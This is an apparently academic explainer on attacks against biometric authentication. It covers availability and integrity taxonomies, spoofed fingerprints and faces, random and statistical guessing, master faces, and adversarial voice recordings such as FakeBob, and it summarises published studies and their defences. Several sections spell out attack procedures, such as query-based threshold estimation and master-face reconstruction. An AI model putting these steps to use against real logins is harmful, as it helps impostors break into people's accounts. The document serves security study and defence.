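| Attack on the login | Errors make it unusable (2006) | Denial of service, usually by refusals (2010) | Legitimate users lose access (2014) | No timely, reliable access (2025) | Broad loss of accuracy (poisoning research) |
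|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil one customer's template so that only this customer fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poison the extractor so that half of all impostors get in and customers notice nothing | No, unless the bank switches it off | No | No | No | Yes, if the test data contain enough impostors |
| Slow every decision to ten minutes without changing any | No | Yes | Only if callers give up | Yes | No |
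| Fail on purpose until an account locks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The disagreement over whether locking out a single customer counts as an availability attack matters most for biometrics. The 2006 paper's table covers this attack, since it includes errors that make a system unusable "for one person or service". But *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, pairs indiscriminate poisoning with availability and targeted poisoning with integrity. It does so even though it defines an availability violation as a denial of service to legitimate users and lists the breadth of an attack as a separate property. In practice, the pairing merges two of the taxonomy's three axes and leaves no category for a targeted availability attack.

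Vassilev and colleagues, who credit that survey with inspiring their classes of poisoning, index targeted poisoning only under integrity. Their definition of integrity allows this because it covers any predictions that "align with the adversary's objective", including the rejection a saboteur wants when shutting out one customer. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of conference slides, shortens the definition to causing incorrect model output. Under that wording, every false reject is an integrity violation, even one that shuts a customer out of their own account, so the distinction between integrity and availability seems of little use to a bank.

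Integrity attacks are also sometimes misclassified as availability attacks. Vassilev and colleagues include among availability attacks one on detectors that protect industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its signals. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore them, so that later attacks go undetected. Under the 2010 definitions this is an integrity attack, because the attacker gets past the detector and nobody loses any service.

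Sometimes the "attacker" has the better claim to the data. *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (2024) treats availability attacks as a way to protect privacy: owners alter their data before anyone can copy it, so that a model trained on the copies performs badly. (A point cloud is a set of points in space that records an object's shape.) If someone did this with photographs of their face, a company that had collected the photographs without permission would get a less accurate model. By the definition in the poisoning papers, that loss of accuracy makes this an availability attack. Under the rule about access, it is a violation only if the company was entitled to the data.

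The protection weakens quickly when owners alter less of the training data. The resulting model was right on 65% of test cases with 99% of the data altered, 79% with 90% altered, and 87% with 30% altered. *Beyond Full Poisoning* likewise observes that existing attacks of this type usually have to alter the whole training set. It uses "availability attack" only for these attacks and calls those that may add new samples "indiscriminate data poisoning", although both reduce overall accuracy. Cinà and colleagues use the two names for the same thing.

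For a login, the best definition of availability is Biggio and colleagues' plus NIST's requirement of timeliness. It covers the lockout, which involves no classification error, and the ruined template, which hardly affects the average. It excludes the poisoned extractor that only lets impostors in. The bank would urgently want to know about that attack too, but for a different reason, and would respond differently.

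### What overall accuracy hides

Defining availability as accuracy also has a practical drawback, because accuracy responds very unequally to the two violations. Without an attack, the invented voice login at its threshold of 3.09 makes 301 errors across 1,000 impostor attempts and 10,000 genuine ones, an error rate of 2.7%.

Suppose an integrity attack raises impostors' scores by 1.81 on average, perhaps because the impostors have obtained moderately good voice clones. Their mean score is now 1.81 instead of 0, and

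FAR = 1 − Φ(3.09 − 1.81) = 1 − Φ(1.28) = 10%.

Suppose instead that an availability attack lowers genuine users' scores by 1.63, perhaps through spoiled templates. Their mean falls from 4.97 to 3.34, and the false reject rate becomes

FRR = Φ(3.09 − 3.34) = Φ(−0.25) = 40%.

| | FAR | FRR | Impostors accepted | Genuine attempts refused | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.1% | 3% | 1 | 300 | 2.7% |
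| Integrity attack | 10% | 3% | 100 | 300 | 3.6% |
| Availability attack | 0.1% | 40% | 1 | 4,000 | 36% |

The integrity attack lets in 100 times as many impostors, yet overall accuracy falls only from 97.3% to 96.4%. The availability attack, which moves the scores by a slightly smaller distance, is impossible to miss. The difference comes from the mix of callers. If w is the share of attempts that come from impostors, then

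total error = w × FAR + (1 − w) × FRR,

and w is only 1/11 here. Even if every impostor got in, the login would still be right 88% of the time. The 99 extra false accepts also have the same effect on the total as a rise in FRR from 3% to about 4%, which a winter of colds and hoarse voices might produce.

In a real bank, w, the share of login attempts that are hostile, is likely to be far smaller. With the call volumes that HSBC UK reported for 2019 and the invented login's error rates, the same integrity attack would let in about 1,700 impostors instead of 17, but total error would rise only from 2.99% to 3.01%. If half of the attempts were hostile, as may be the case for a spam filter, total error would rise from 1.6% to 6.5%, and someone would probably investigate.

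If a bank tracked only its refusals, the integrity attack would look to a manager like a small improvement in service. Refusals would fall from 1,299 to 1,200 because the login would turn away fewer impostors.

Accuracy can rise while security gets worse. When the login is not under attack, lowering the threshold to 2.33 would cut its total error from 2.7% to about 0.5%, so an engineer told to maximise accuracy would lower it and let in ten times as many impostors.

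Vassilev and colleagues write that standard performance metrics, including the F1 score and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), usually reveal availability poisoning. Neither solves the problem for a login. AUC falls from 0.9998 to 0.987 under the integrity attack and to 0.991 under the availability attack, but the drop doesn't show which attack occurred, because AUC in this model depends only on the distance between the two humps, not on which one moved.

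The F1 score also depends on which class is called positive, because its formula leaves out true negatives. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The same integrity attack on the same login lowers F1 from 98.5% to 98.0% if acceptance is positive, and from 87% to 82% if "impostor" is positive, as it would be for Barreno and colleagues.

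Papernot and colleagues trace the weakness of accuracy as a measure to learning theory. The usual guarantees for a trained model concern its expected error, an average weighted by how often each input occurs. A model can do very badly on inputs that almost never occur, such as calls from impostors, especially those with a good voice clone, and still have excellent accuracy. An adversary can supply those inputs repeatedly.

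The argument does not depend on the sign convention. On a watch-list with a single entry and the same matcher, a fraudster whose disguise lowers their score by 1.63 escapes 40% of the time, the same rate as for refused customers in the login example. Few callers are on the list, so missing the fraudster barely changes the total. Raising strangers' scores by 1.81 would wrongly flag 10% of honest callers, who would complain immediately.

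Some availability attacks, however, hardly change a model's average accuracy, such as those that target one customer or only slow the model down. Cinà and colleagues consider a firm that pays an outsider to train its model and then checks the model's accuracy before using it. The check would catch poisoning that lowered accuracy but could miss a "sponge" attack, which slows the model without making it less accurate.

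Reporting FAR separately from FRR would expose the integrity attack in the table, but not all others. For example, an outside trainer could build in a backdoor that makes the extractor give a high score to any recording containing a certain faint tone. Unless the test recordings contain the tone, the measured FAR will stay at 0.1%. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed keeping a test set of known intrusions and their variants, and running it after each round of training to see whether the system has started to let more of them through. The equivalent for a voice login would be a collection of recorded spoofs, although it could reveal a backdoor only if it included the right tone.

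## Getting an impostor accepted: spoofs and guessed inputs

An attacker who cannot tamper with a login's training data or stored templates can still look for an input that the system will accept. In the taxonomy, this is an exploratory integrity attack. The obvious input is a copy of the customer's face or fingerprint, which raises the impostor's score. A classifier may also accept inputs that resemble no human being, or inputs that resemble many people at once. The false accept rate (FAR) does not predict how often any of these attacks will succeed, because it measures how often the system accepts ordinary strangers.

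### One fake against two checks

Some logins ask for two traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, in the hope that an attacker will have to copy both. In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues tested that hope with a simulation. They took NIST's published matching scores for 517 people, with one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person from each matcher. They fitted a fusion rule to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The rule multiplies two likelihood ratios and accepts the user if

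[g₁(x) / i₁(x)] × [g₂(y) / i₂(y)] ≥ t,

where x is the fingerprint score, y is the face score, t is the threshold, and g and i are the heights of the genuine and impostor humps for each matcher.

The researchers simulated spoofs without making any fakes. To simulate a copied fingerprint, they replaced the impostor's fingerprint score with a genuine user's and left the impostor's face score unchanged. They did the reverse for a copied face. The attacker they assumed knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but nothing about the fusion rule.

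At the chosen threshold, the system had a FAR of 0.1% and a genuine acceptance rate (GAR) of 90%. Copying the face raised FAR to about 10%, and copying the fingerprint raised it to about 70%, while GAR stayed at 90%. The two attack figures are approximate because the test data held only about 100 genuine pairs of scores, but they are about 100 and 700 times the original FAR, so even large errors would still leave a big increase.

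An invented example shows why one copy is enough. Suppose all scores follow bell curves, with the genuine and impostor curves centered 4 standard deviations apart for fingerprints and 2 apart for faces. An impostor presents a perfect copy of the customer's fingerprint along with their own face. A typical genuine fingerprint score is about 3,000 times as likely to come from the customer as from a stranger. A typical impostor face score is only about 7 times as likely to come from a stranger as from the customer. The combined ratio is about 400 in favor of the customer, well above the threshold of 46 that gives a FAR of 0.1%, so the system accepts the impostor.

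The rule is reasonable given the data it is based on. Ordinary impostors rarely score well on fingerprints, so a very high fingerprint score with a low face score suggests a genuine customer whose face happened to match poorly.

When the calculation includes the spread of scores, the invented system accepts 92% of genuine attempts, 69% of perfect fingerprint copies and 1.4% of perfect face copies. The last figure is far below the 10% in the simulation, so the bell curves explain the weakness better than they predict its size. With the fingerprint matcher alone, at the same FAR, the login would accept 82% of both genuine attempts and perfect copies. Adding the face check therefore cuts rejections of genuine attempts from 18% to 8%, but the system still accepts most perfect fingerprint copies. Requiring a pass from each matcher separately would resist forgery better, but one bad photograph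 would then be enough to turn a customer away.

### How close real fakes come

Biggio and colleagues warned that assuming perfect copies might be too pessimistic. Two of their other studies used actual fakes. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) confirmed that a fake of one trait can defeat a system that checks two, but also found that assuming the worst case can overstate the danger.

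Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, measured how far real fakes fall short. They modelled a fake's score as

fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score,

with α between 0 and 1. A fake with α = 0 does no better than a stranger's own trait, and one with α = 1 scores like the real thing. Because some copies come out better than others, α varies from fake to fake, and the table gives averages.

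| Fake | Average α |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint in alginate, or in silicone from a 2009 collection | 0.08 |
| Fingerprint in gelatin | 0.23 |
| Fingerprint in latex, or in silicone from a 2011 collection | 0.40 |
| Face photographs taken without the target's help, or wearable 3D masks | 0.38 |
| Face photographs taken with the target's help, in two collections | 0.78 and 0.91 |

The fingerprint fakes did poorly even though their targets had cooperated by pressing a finger into a mould. An attacker working from a fingerprint left on a glass would probably do worse. The fake's material affected α more than the system under attack did. Latex fakes gave similar values across different sensors and matchers, while latex and alginate fakes gave very different values on the same sensors and matchers.

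Given these results, the fingerprint is still the more dangerous trait to copy, but by a much smaller margin than in the 2014 simulation. In the invented two-trait login, replacing the perfect fingerprint with latex ones as variable as those in the study (α has a standard deviation of 0.26) cuts the attacker's success from 69% to about 10%, which is still 100 times the measured FAR. Replacing the perfect face copy with the better collection of photographs would reduce success only from 1.4% to about 1%.

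The harm to a bank also depends on how many impostors use a fake. Biggio and colleagues define a global FAR as the average over ordinary and spoofing impostors, weighted by how common each is. If one impostor in 100 had a perfect fake fingerprint and the rest had no fake, the global FAR in the 2014 system would be 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 70%, or about 0.8%. That is eight times the advertised rate, and most of it comes from the 1% of impostors with a fake.

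### Face spoofing since then

The matchers in those experiments are old, but photographs can still fool better ones. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews earlier tests of face recognition and observes that the systems that recognise real faces best also tend to be the easiest to spoof. This makes sense because engineers train matchers to ignore changes in lighting, camera and image quality, which account for much of the difference between a face and a good picture of it.

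The usual measure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate, the share of spoof attempts in which the system accepts the attacker as the target. Most of the figures below come from that review, and the last comes from *Ghost Attack* (2026), which adapts nineteenth-century optical illusions to fool cameras.

| Spoof | Threshold | Spoof attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs and replayed videos | Differs between studies | Over 90%, with a few exceptions |
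| 3D masks in earlier studies | Differs between studies | Over 78% for most matchers, 65.7% for one |
| Custom silicone masks of eight people, two commercial systems | FAR of 0.1% | 28.2% in the worst case |
| The same silicone masks | FAR of 0.01% | The systems kept them out |
| "Ghost" illusion | False match rate of 5% | Up to 32.75% |

The silicone masks helped an attacker far more than the ghost illusion did, even though the illusion's success rate was slightly higher. The masks multiplied the attacker's chances by 282, and the illusion by less than 7, because at the illusion's threshold an ordinary stranger already gets in 5% of the time (middle column). A false match rate of 5% is also 500 times the maximum NIST allows, and no bank should use that threshold for logins.

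*Ghost Attack* reports success rates per frame and per video, counting a video as a success if the system accepts any one of its frames. That is fair for a login that keeps checking frames until one matches, but such a login also gives an ordinary impostor many chances. With a 5% chance per frame and 20 independent frames, a stranger would get in 64% of the time. The true figure would be lower because frames of the same face are far from independent, but it would still be the right baseline for the attack's per-video success rate.

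The illusion is interesting mainly because its images fooled the face matcher, a liveness detector and a detector of morphs (pictures that blend two people's faces). At zero strength the camera sees only a live face, and the attack adds to that image. Most attacks in the table faced only a matcher. A liveness detector in front of the matcher would stop many prints and masks, but in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), only one of nine commercial detectors wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of real users in every condition.

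### Getting past the camera

Prints, masks and illusions all have to fool the system after being photographed by its camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and sends the login software a prepared file, which might be a genuine recording of the customer or a deepfake. A detector that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen won't find them in that file.

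*On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) describes several ways an attacker can feed inputs to a biometric system. A company may misconfigure its online interface so that outsiders can send it data directly. On an Android phone, a software testing tool can supply prepared inputs, and so can a malicious replacement part inside the device. In some systems, the phone extracts the features itself and sends them as a list of numbers instead of sending a picture. This saves bandwidth and reveals less about the user.

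With injection, the attacker also doesn't have to send anything that looks like a face. Zhao and colleagues asked what would happen if the attacker sent random numbers.

### Why FAR does not measure random guessing

Rescale every feature so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the extractor produces n features, all possible inputs fill an n-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. The classifier divides this cube into an acceptance region, A, and a rejection region. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary impostors at point x, which is high where other people's features are common and close to zero where nobody's features fall. Then

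FAR = ∫ p(x) dx over A,

because an ordinary impostor gets in only by landing inside A. An attacker who picks points uniformly at random has a constant density of 1, so

chance of success per guess = ∫ 1 dx over A = the volume of A.

FAR measures the share of impostors whose samples fall inside the acceptance region, while a random guesser's success depends on the region's size. A very large region can therefore have a tiny FAR if almost no impostors' samples fall inside it, yet still be easy to hit with random inputs.

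Zhao and colleagues give an example with one feature. All the customer's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it, so the classifier draws its boundary at 0.5. Its FAR and false reject rate (FRR) are both zero, but it accepts a random number between 0 and 1 half the time.

The problem can persist even with hundreds of features. In the researchers' face data, which had 512 features, the region spanned by a user's own samples filled on average about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the cube. Random guessing would be hopeless if the classifier drew its boundary tightly around that region, but training doesn't require it to. Training penalizes errors only on the training examples, and most of the cube contains no examples, so the classifier can assign the empty space to either side without increasing the penalty. When the researchers divided the range of one face feature into 100 intervals, 24 contained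 no samples from either the user or the other people in the training data.

To see how much of the empty space real classifiers give away, they rebuilt login systems for faces, voices, walking patterns and touchscreen swipes. For each user they trained a separate classifier to tell that person's samples from other people's, then tried a million random feature lists on it. They compared four types of classifier. Two were support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, with either a straight or a curved boundary. The third was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the fourth was a neural network. These are the averages for faces, with "random images" meaning pictures made of random pixels:

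| Classifier | FAR | Random features accepted | Random images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% | 2% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |

An attacker who knows only how many features to send needs an average of 1.3 guesses to be accepted by the random forest. Across all four traits, the system accepted random features at a rate above its equal error rate (EER) in 9 of 16 combinations of trait and classifier.

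However, the 78% figure applies only when the interface accepts feature lists. When the attacker could inject only pictures, the same random forest accepted 2% of them, less than its FAR. Random pictures occupy a tiny part of the feature space, so their success depends on whether that part lies inside the acceptance region. It often did for the support vector machine with a curved boundary, which accepted random pictures much more often than random features.

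Some users are also much more vulnerable than the average. In the walking data, some users' classifiers accepted nearly every random input, although their FAR was around 20%. High variation in these users' samples may be the cause. In experiments on artificial data, the more a user's samples varied compared with other people's, the larger the acceptance region grew, until it filled almost the whole cube. The user's measured FAR and FRR rose only slightly.

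Raising the threshold did not reliably solve the problem. It helped with the random forest, whose trees tend to give conflicting predictions in regions with no training data, but the support vector machines often still accepted random inputs at almost any threshold.

### Teaching the classifier about empty space

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose filling the empty space with random feature lists, which they label as impostors and add to the training data. A third of the examples then come from the user, a third from other people and a third from this noise. For each feature, they draw the noise from a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has an adjustable shape, and skew it away from the user's average.

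For the random forest on faces, acceptance of random features fell from 78% to zero, while FAR stayed at 3%. After the change, random features were accepted less often than ordinary impostors in 14 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were the linear support vector machines for faces (11% against a FAR of 6.5%) and for voices. Noise probably helped so little there because a straight boundary cannot enclose the user's data.

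The noise did little to stop classifiers from accepting random pictures, because it almost never fell in the tiny region where their features land. After the researchers also added features from random pictures to the training data, no classifier accepted more than 3% of such pictures. These additions usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but the neural network's EER on touchscreen swipes rose from 32.5% to 37.5% with the noise alone.

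Logins that compare a new sample directly with a template, like the voice login described at the start, are much less exposed to guessed inputs. Their acceptance region is small because they accept only what lies close to the template. With 512 features, the cosine similarity between a template and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.044. If the threshold were 0.3, a random guess would have to score nearly seven standard deviations above the average, which happens less than once in a billion tries. In the artificial data, a cosine matcher accepted almost no random inputs, though its EER was higher than that of the trained classifiers.

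### Guessing from what people have in common

An attacker can do better than random noise by using data from other people. People's typing and swiping habits overlap, so the habits of a large group are a reasonable first guess at a stranger's. An early attack of this kind, MasterKey, targeted logins that check a user's typing rhythm. It submitted the average rhythm of more than 3,000 people and, if that failed, moved away from the average in steps. The first guess opened roughly 5% to 30% of accounts.

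The average is a poor guess when people fall into several distinct groups. *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks* (Habib, Khan and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes an attack that looks for where people's data overlap most. The attack sorts the crowd's data into clusters and draws a many-dimensional box around each person's data within a cluster. Its first guess is the centre of the region where the most boxes overlap. The researchers split each set of volunteers in two and used one half's data to attack the other half, so the attack never drew on its targets' own data.

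They tried the attack on typing, swiping, mouse movements, walking and voices, with four types of classifier. On average, the first guess succeeded against 37% of victims, compared with 19% for the best earlier method, and five guesses succeeded against 67%. The table shows the results for support vector machines. Its last column gives a rough baseline, the chance that at least one of five unrelated strangers would get in if each had a probability of success equal to the EER.

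| Trait | EER | Victims beaten by first guess | Victims beaten within five guesses | Five ordinary strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 7% | 14% | 52% | 30% |
| Walking | 11% | 31% | 61% | 44% |
| Swiping | 23% | 43% | 92% | 73% |
| Mouse movements | 29% | 92% | 100% | 82% |

Much of the success within five guesses thus comes from weak logins and repeated tries. A mouse-movement login that mistakes a stranger for the user 29% of the time would give little protection against five tries. The crowd's data helps most on the first guess, making it two to three times as effective as a stranger's attempt. This matters to an attacker who wants to avoid a lockout.

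Habib and colleagues also built a detector for these attacks. After a failed guess, an efficient attacker tries something quite different, whereas a real user who has been refused tends to produce a similar sample again. The detector measures how far two or three consecutive samples lie from each other and from the user's normal behaviour. It also uses whether the login accepted them. On average it caught 94% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3% of the users' own samples.

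The 3% largely reflects the researchers' choice to set the alarm at the 97th percentile of each user's own scores. The 94% is less reassuring than it looks, because they tested the detector only on victims who had survived the first guess. The detector needs at least two samples, so it cannot protect anyone defeated by the first guess. They left out mouse movements because too few victims survived long enough to provide data. An attacker could evade the detector by taking smaller steps between guesses, but this would use up more attempts and make an ordinary limit on failures more effective.

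### Master faces

Habib and colleagues did not attack faces or fingerprints, which they considered more distinctive. But faces also have crowded regions, and other researchers had already tried to exploit them with "master faces", synthetic pictures designed to match as many people as possible. Master faces worked against older systems, but follow-up studies found that they did no better than a stranger's face against modern ones.

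Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, revived the idea by taking advantage of how companies build face logins. Many rent the matcher from a commercial service such as Amazon Rekognition, and it is often public knowledge which one they use. An attacker can open an account with the same service and study the matcher there, without using up any attempts on the login itself. The attack has four steps:

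1. The attacker submits pairs of face pictures to the service and works out the cosine similarity of each pair from the confidence score that comes back.
2. From the table of similarities, the attacker reconstructs how the templates lie relative to one another. If the columns of a matrix A are the unknown templates, the table is S = AᵀA, and factoring S gives a matrix L = RA, where R is an unknown rotation. This is like drawing a map from the distances between towns without knowing which way is north.
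3. The attacker looks for a small set of points that together lie close enough to match as many templates as possible. The unknown rotation does no harm, because it leaves all the distances unchanged.
4. For each chosen point, the attacker reconstructs a picture of a face, using the service's scores as a guide, and then tries the pictures on the login one after another.

The attacker needs no picture of the victim and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. In tests on open-source matchers and Amazon's service, with 5 to 30 attempts allowed, master faces succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as strangers' faces when the false match rate was 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.5 times as often when it was 1 in 100,000. The queries cost at most $100.

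The chances remain small in absolute terms. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, thirty attempts with strangers' faces would open about 0.3% of accounts, and thirty pictures that succeed eight times as often would open about 2.4%. A thief who wants one particular customer's money would do better with a photograph of that customer. But a thief willing to rob any customer could try those thirty pictures on 10,000 accounts and open about 240, when the bank would have expected 30 based on its FAR.

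## Attacks on speaker verification and speaker identification

An attacker can get past a voice system by altering a recording, replaying or cloning a customer's voice, or building one voice that matches many customers. The attacker's gain depends on whether the system verifies or identifies speakers, and one kind of identification system cannot reject anyone.

### Three tasks and their errors

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines three tasks by their decision rules. Let S_i(x) be the score of recording x against the template of enrolled speaker i, and let t be the threshold.

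- Verification accepts the recording if its score against the claimed speaker's template reaches t, and rejects it otherwise.
- Closed-set identification names the enrolled speaker with the highest score, however low that score is.
- Open-set identification also finds the highest score, but names that speaker only if the score reaches t. Otherwise it rejects the recording.

A program that labels each remark in a meeting transcript with a participant's name might use closed-set identification. HSBC uses open-set identification when it searches a library of fraudsters' voices, and so does a lock that opens for any of five residents.

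| Task | When a stranger speaks | When an enrolled speaker speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | False accept | False reject |
| Closed-set identification | Always a wrong name | Another speaker's name |
| Open-set identification | False accept, under somebody's name | False reject, or another speaker's name |

Suppose five people enrol in a system with the invented login's scores, which average 0 for impostors and 4.97 for genuine users. Closed-set identification, which picks the highest-scoring template, would confuse one enrolled speaker with another about 0.09% of the time. Verification at the usual threshold of 3.09 would refuse 3% of the same recordings. But the closed-set system would give every stranger one of the five names, while an open-set system with that threshold would misidentify a stranger about 0.5% of the time (1 − 0.999^5).

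In speaker verification, an attacker who causes a false accept violates integrity, and one who causes a false reject violates availability. Open-set identification adds a third error, mistaking one enrolled speaker for another, which can violate both. If an attack makes the system identify Alice as Bob, Alice can get into Bob's account but not her own. An outsider's task also depends on what each identity gives access to. An outsider can open a lock shared by five residents by being identified as any of them, but must be identified as Bob to take money from Bob's account.

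A closed-set identification system never rejects anyone, so an attacker cannot cause a false reject. The attacker can still violate availability by making the system identify Alice as someone else, which denies her the access she would have under her own name. Integrity is weaker still, because the system gives every stranger an enrolled speaker's name even without an attack. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, call closed-set identification "uniquely vulnerable" for that reason. It is suitable only where something else already keeps strangers out, such as in an invitation-only meeting.

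Speaker recognition researchers also use "targeted" differently from Barreno and colleagues. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, call an attack on identification targeted if the attacker wants the system to return one particular name, and non-targeted if any wrong name, or no name, will do. They count every attack on verification as targeted, since the system can only answer yes or no. Trying one recording on a million accounts would therefore be targeted by their definition, but indiscriminate in Barreno and colleagues' sense.

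### Optimising a recording

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, by optimisation, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In FakeBob, the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, the attacker starts with a recording of somebody other than the victim and adds a faint signal to it. No point of the sound wave may move by more than a limit ε, on a scale where the wave runs from −1 to 1. Within that limit, the attacker minimises a loss, a number that falls as the recording gets closer to success. For verification, the loss is

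f(x) = max{t − S(x), −κ}.

Suppose the recording starts with a score of 0.5 in the invented login, where the threshold is 3.09. Its loss is then 2.59. The loss falls as the score rises, and when it reaches zero the login accepts the recording. If the margin κ is 0, the search ends there, but if κ is 1, it continues until the score is 4.09. A recording that exceeds the threshold by a margin is more likely to be accepted despite background noise, or by a different system that scores it a little lower.

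For open-set identification, an attacker who wants to pass for a particular victim v uses

f(x) = max{max(t, highest S_i(x) among the other speakers) − S_v(x), −κ}.

The victim's score must now exceed both the threshold, t, and every other enrolled speaker's score. If another speaker scores 3.6, a score of 3.09 for the victim is too low. An attacker willing to be identified as any enrolled speaker replaces the first term with t minus the highest score among the enrolled speakers. For closed-set identification, the attacker leaves out t.

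FakeBob assumes that the attacker can see scores and decisions but not the threshold. Methods for attacking image classifiers offered no help with this, because those classifiers have no threshold to pass. The attacker therefore estimates it:

1. Submit a recording that the system rejects. Its score must be below t.
2. Set a goal that is higher by a tenth of that score, and alter the recording until it reaches the goal.
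3. If the system still rejects the recording, raise the goal by the same amount and continue.
4. As soon as the system accepts, use the recording's current score as the estimate.

For one system with a threshold of 1.45, estimating the threshold took about ten minutes and gave 1.47. An estimate that is slightly too high adds some work, but one that is too low could make the search stop at a recording that the system rejects.

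To find out how to alter the wave, the attacker makes m = 50 copies of the recording, adds a different pattern of random noise u_j to each at strength σ, and submits them all. The average

(1/mσ) Σ f(x + σu_j) u_j

approximates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker moves each point of the wave a small step the other way, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats.

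Chen and colleagues tried this on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service, and on systems they had built from open-source software. One of these systems used GMM-UBM and another used i-vector, both older statistical methods of summarising a voice. A third system, based on a neural network, gave similar results.

| System and task | FAR for ordinary impostors | Attacks that succeeded | Average queries per recording |
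|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector, verification | 11.0% | 99% | 4,200 |
| GMM-UBM, verification | 10.4% | 99% | 1,950 |
| i-vector, open-set | 7.9% | 99% | 4,300 |
| GMM-UBM, open-set | 11.2% | 99% | 1,900 |
| Talentedsoft, verification | 0.15% | 100% | Up to 2,500 |

Talentedsoft accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors but resisted FakeBob no better than the open-source systems, whose lax thresholds let in about 10%. Lax thresholds therefore do not explain the attack's success. The tests were small, with five enrolled speakers per system. On the i-vector verifier, attacks across genders needed about four times as many queries as attacks within one gender.

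The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest spacing them out to avoid creating unusual traffic on the server, but a telephone login gives a caller no score and would lock the account long before the two-thousandth attempt. To attack such a login, the attacker has to prepare the recording on another system and hope that it works on the bank's.

### Whether an attack transfers to another system

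An attack is transferable if it also works on a system other than the one it was made for. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, reported that optimised attacks on voice systems almost never transferred, even between two copies of a system with the same architecture, training data, settings and initial random seed. This was surprising because adversarial pictures often transfer between image classifiers that differ much more. Abdullah and colleagues point out that voice systems process sound through hand-designed steps before it reaches the model, and that many of the models carry information from one moment to the next, which makes optimisation harder.

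Chen and colleagues had more mixed results. Recordings made using their GMM-UBM system passed for the chosen victim 34% to 68% of the time on other open-set systems. Those made using the i-vector system succeeded every time on i-vector systems that differed in one setting, but 5% of the time on the GMM-UBM system.

The two papers' different conclusions may come partly from the strength of the attacks. To make recordings transfer, Chen and colleagues allowed changes 25 times as large as in the direct attack and required a wide margin κ. In one test, widening the margin raised the transfer rate to 100%. Abdullah and colleagues' conclusion also covers systems that transcribe speech, where the attacker has to get a whole sequence of characters right rather than just push a single score over a threshold, as in speaker verification.

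Louder changes to a recording are easier to detect. Chen and colleagues sent their transferred recordings to Microsoft Azure, which returned decisions without scores. Its open-set system identified the speaker as the intended victim in 26% of cases, and as somebody in the group in 41%. Doubling the perturbation limit ε raised these figures to 34% and 57%, but the speech then had less than twice the power of the added noise, compared with about 1,400 times in the direct attack on the i-vector verifier.

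Azure's verification service returned the error "too noisy" for 190 of 200 recordings and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report a 10% success rate, counting only the ten recordings that Azure scored. The rate is 0.5% for an attacker who has to submit all 200. The researchers suspect that the noise check would also reject genuine users in noisy places.

Later attacks transferred better. Kamel and colleagues describe QFA2SR, a 2023 attack that optimises a recording against several substitute models at once and never queries the target. Its success rate reached 89.3% against commercial services, including Azure. Abdullah and colleagues' finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule for speaker recognition, although training the substitutes takes a lot of computing.

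### Playing the recording aloud

If the attacker cannot send a file, the altered recording must still fool the verifier after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. Chen and colleagues played their altered recordings through a small portable speaker to an iPhone one metre away in a quiet room. The i-vector verifier accepted 76% of them and the GMM-UBM verifier accepted all of them. The GMM-UBM verifier also rejected 62% of genuine recordings played in the same way. The altered recordings probably did better because they had been prepared to score well above the threshold, while the genuine ones had not.

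Chen and colleagues played Azure's open-set system only the recordings that had already worked as files, and it accepted 70% of them. Combined with the 26% transfer rate, this suggests that about 18% of all the recordings would have worked over the air.

The attack's success rate against the i-vector open-set system fell with distance, from 100% at one metre to 70% at two, 40% at four and 10% at eight. Loud white noise at 75 decibels cut the success rate to 2%, but it also made the system reject 97% of genuine recordings. Listeners described the attack recordings that worked over the air as noisy in 84.8% of answers, compared with 10.7% for ordinary recordings. The noise could alert people in an office, but no bank employee would hear it during an automated phone call.

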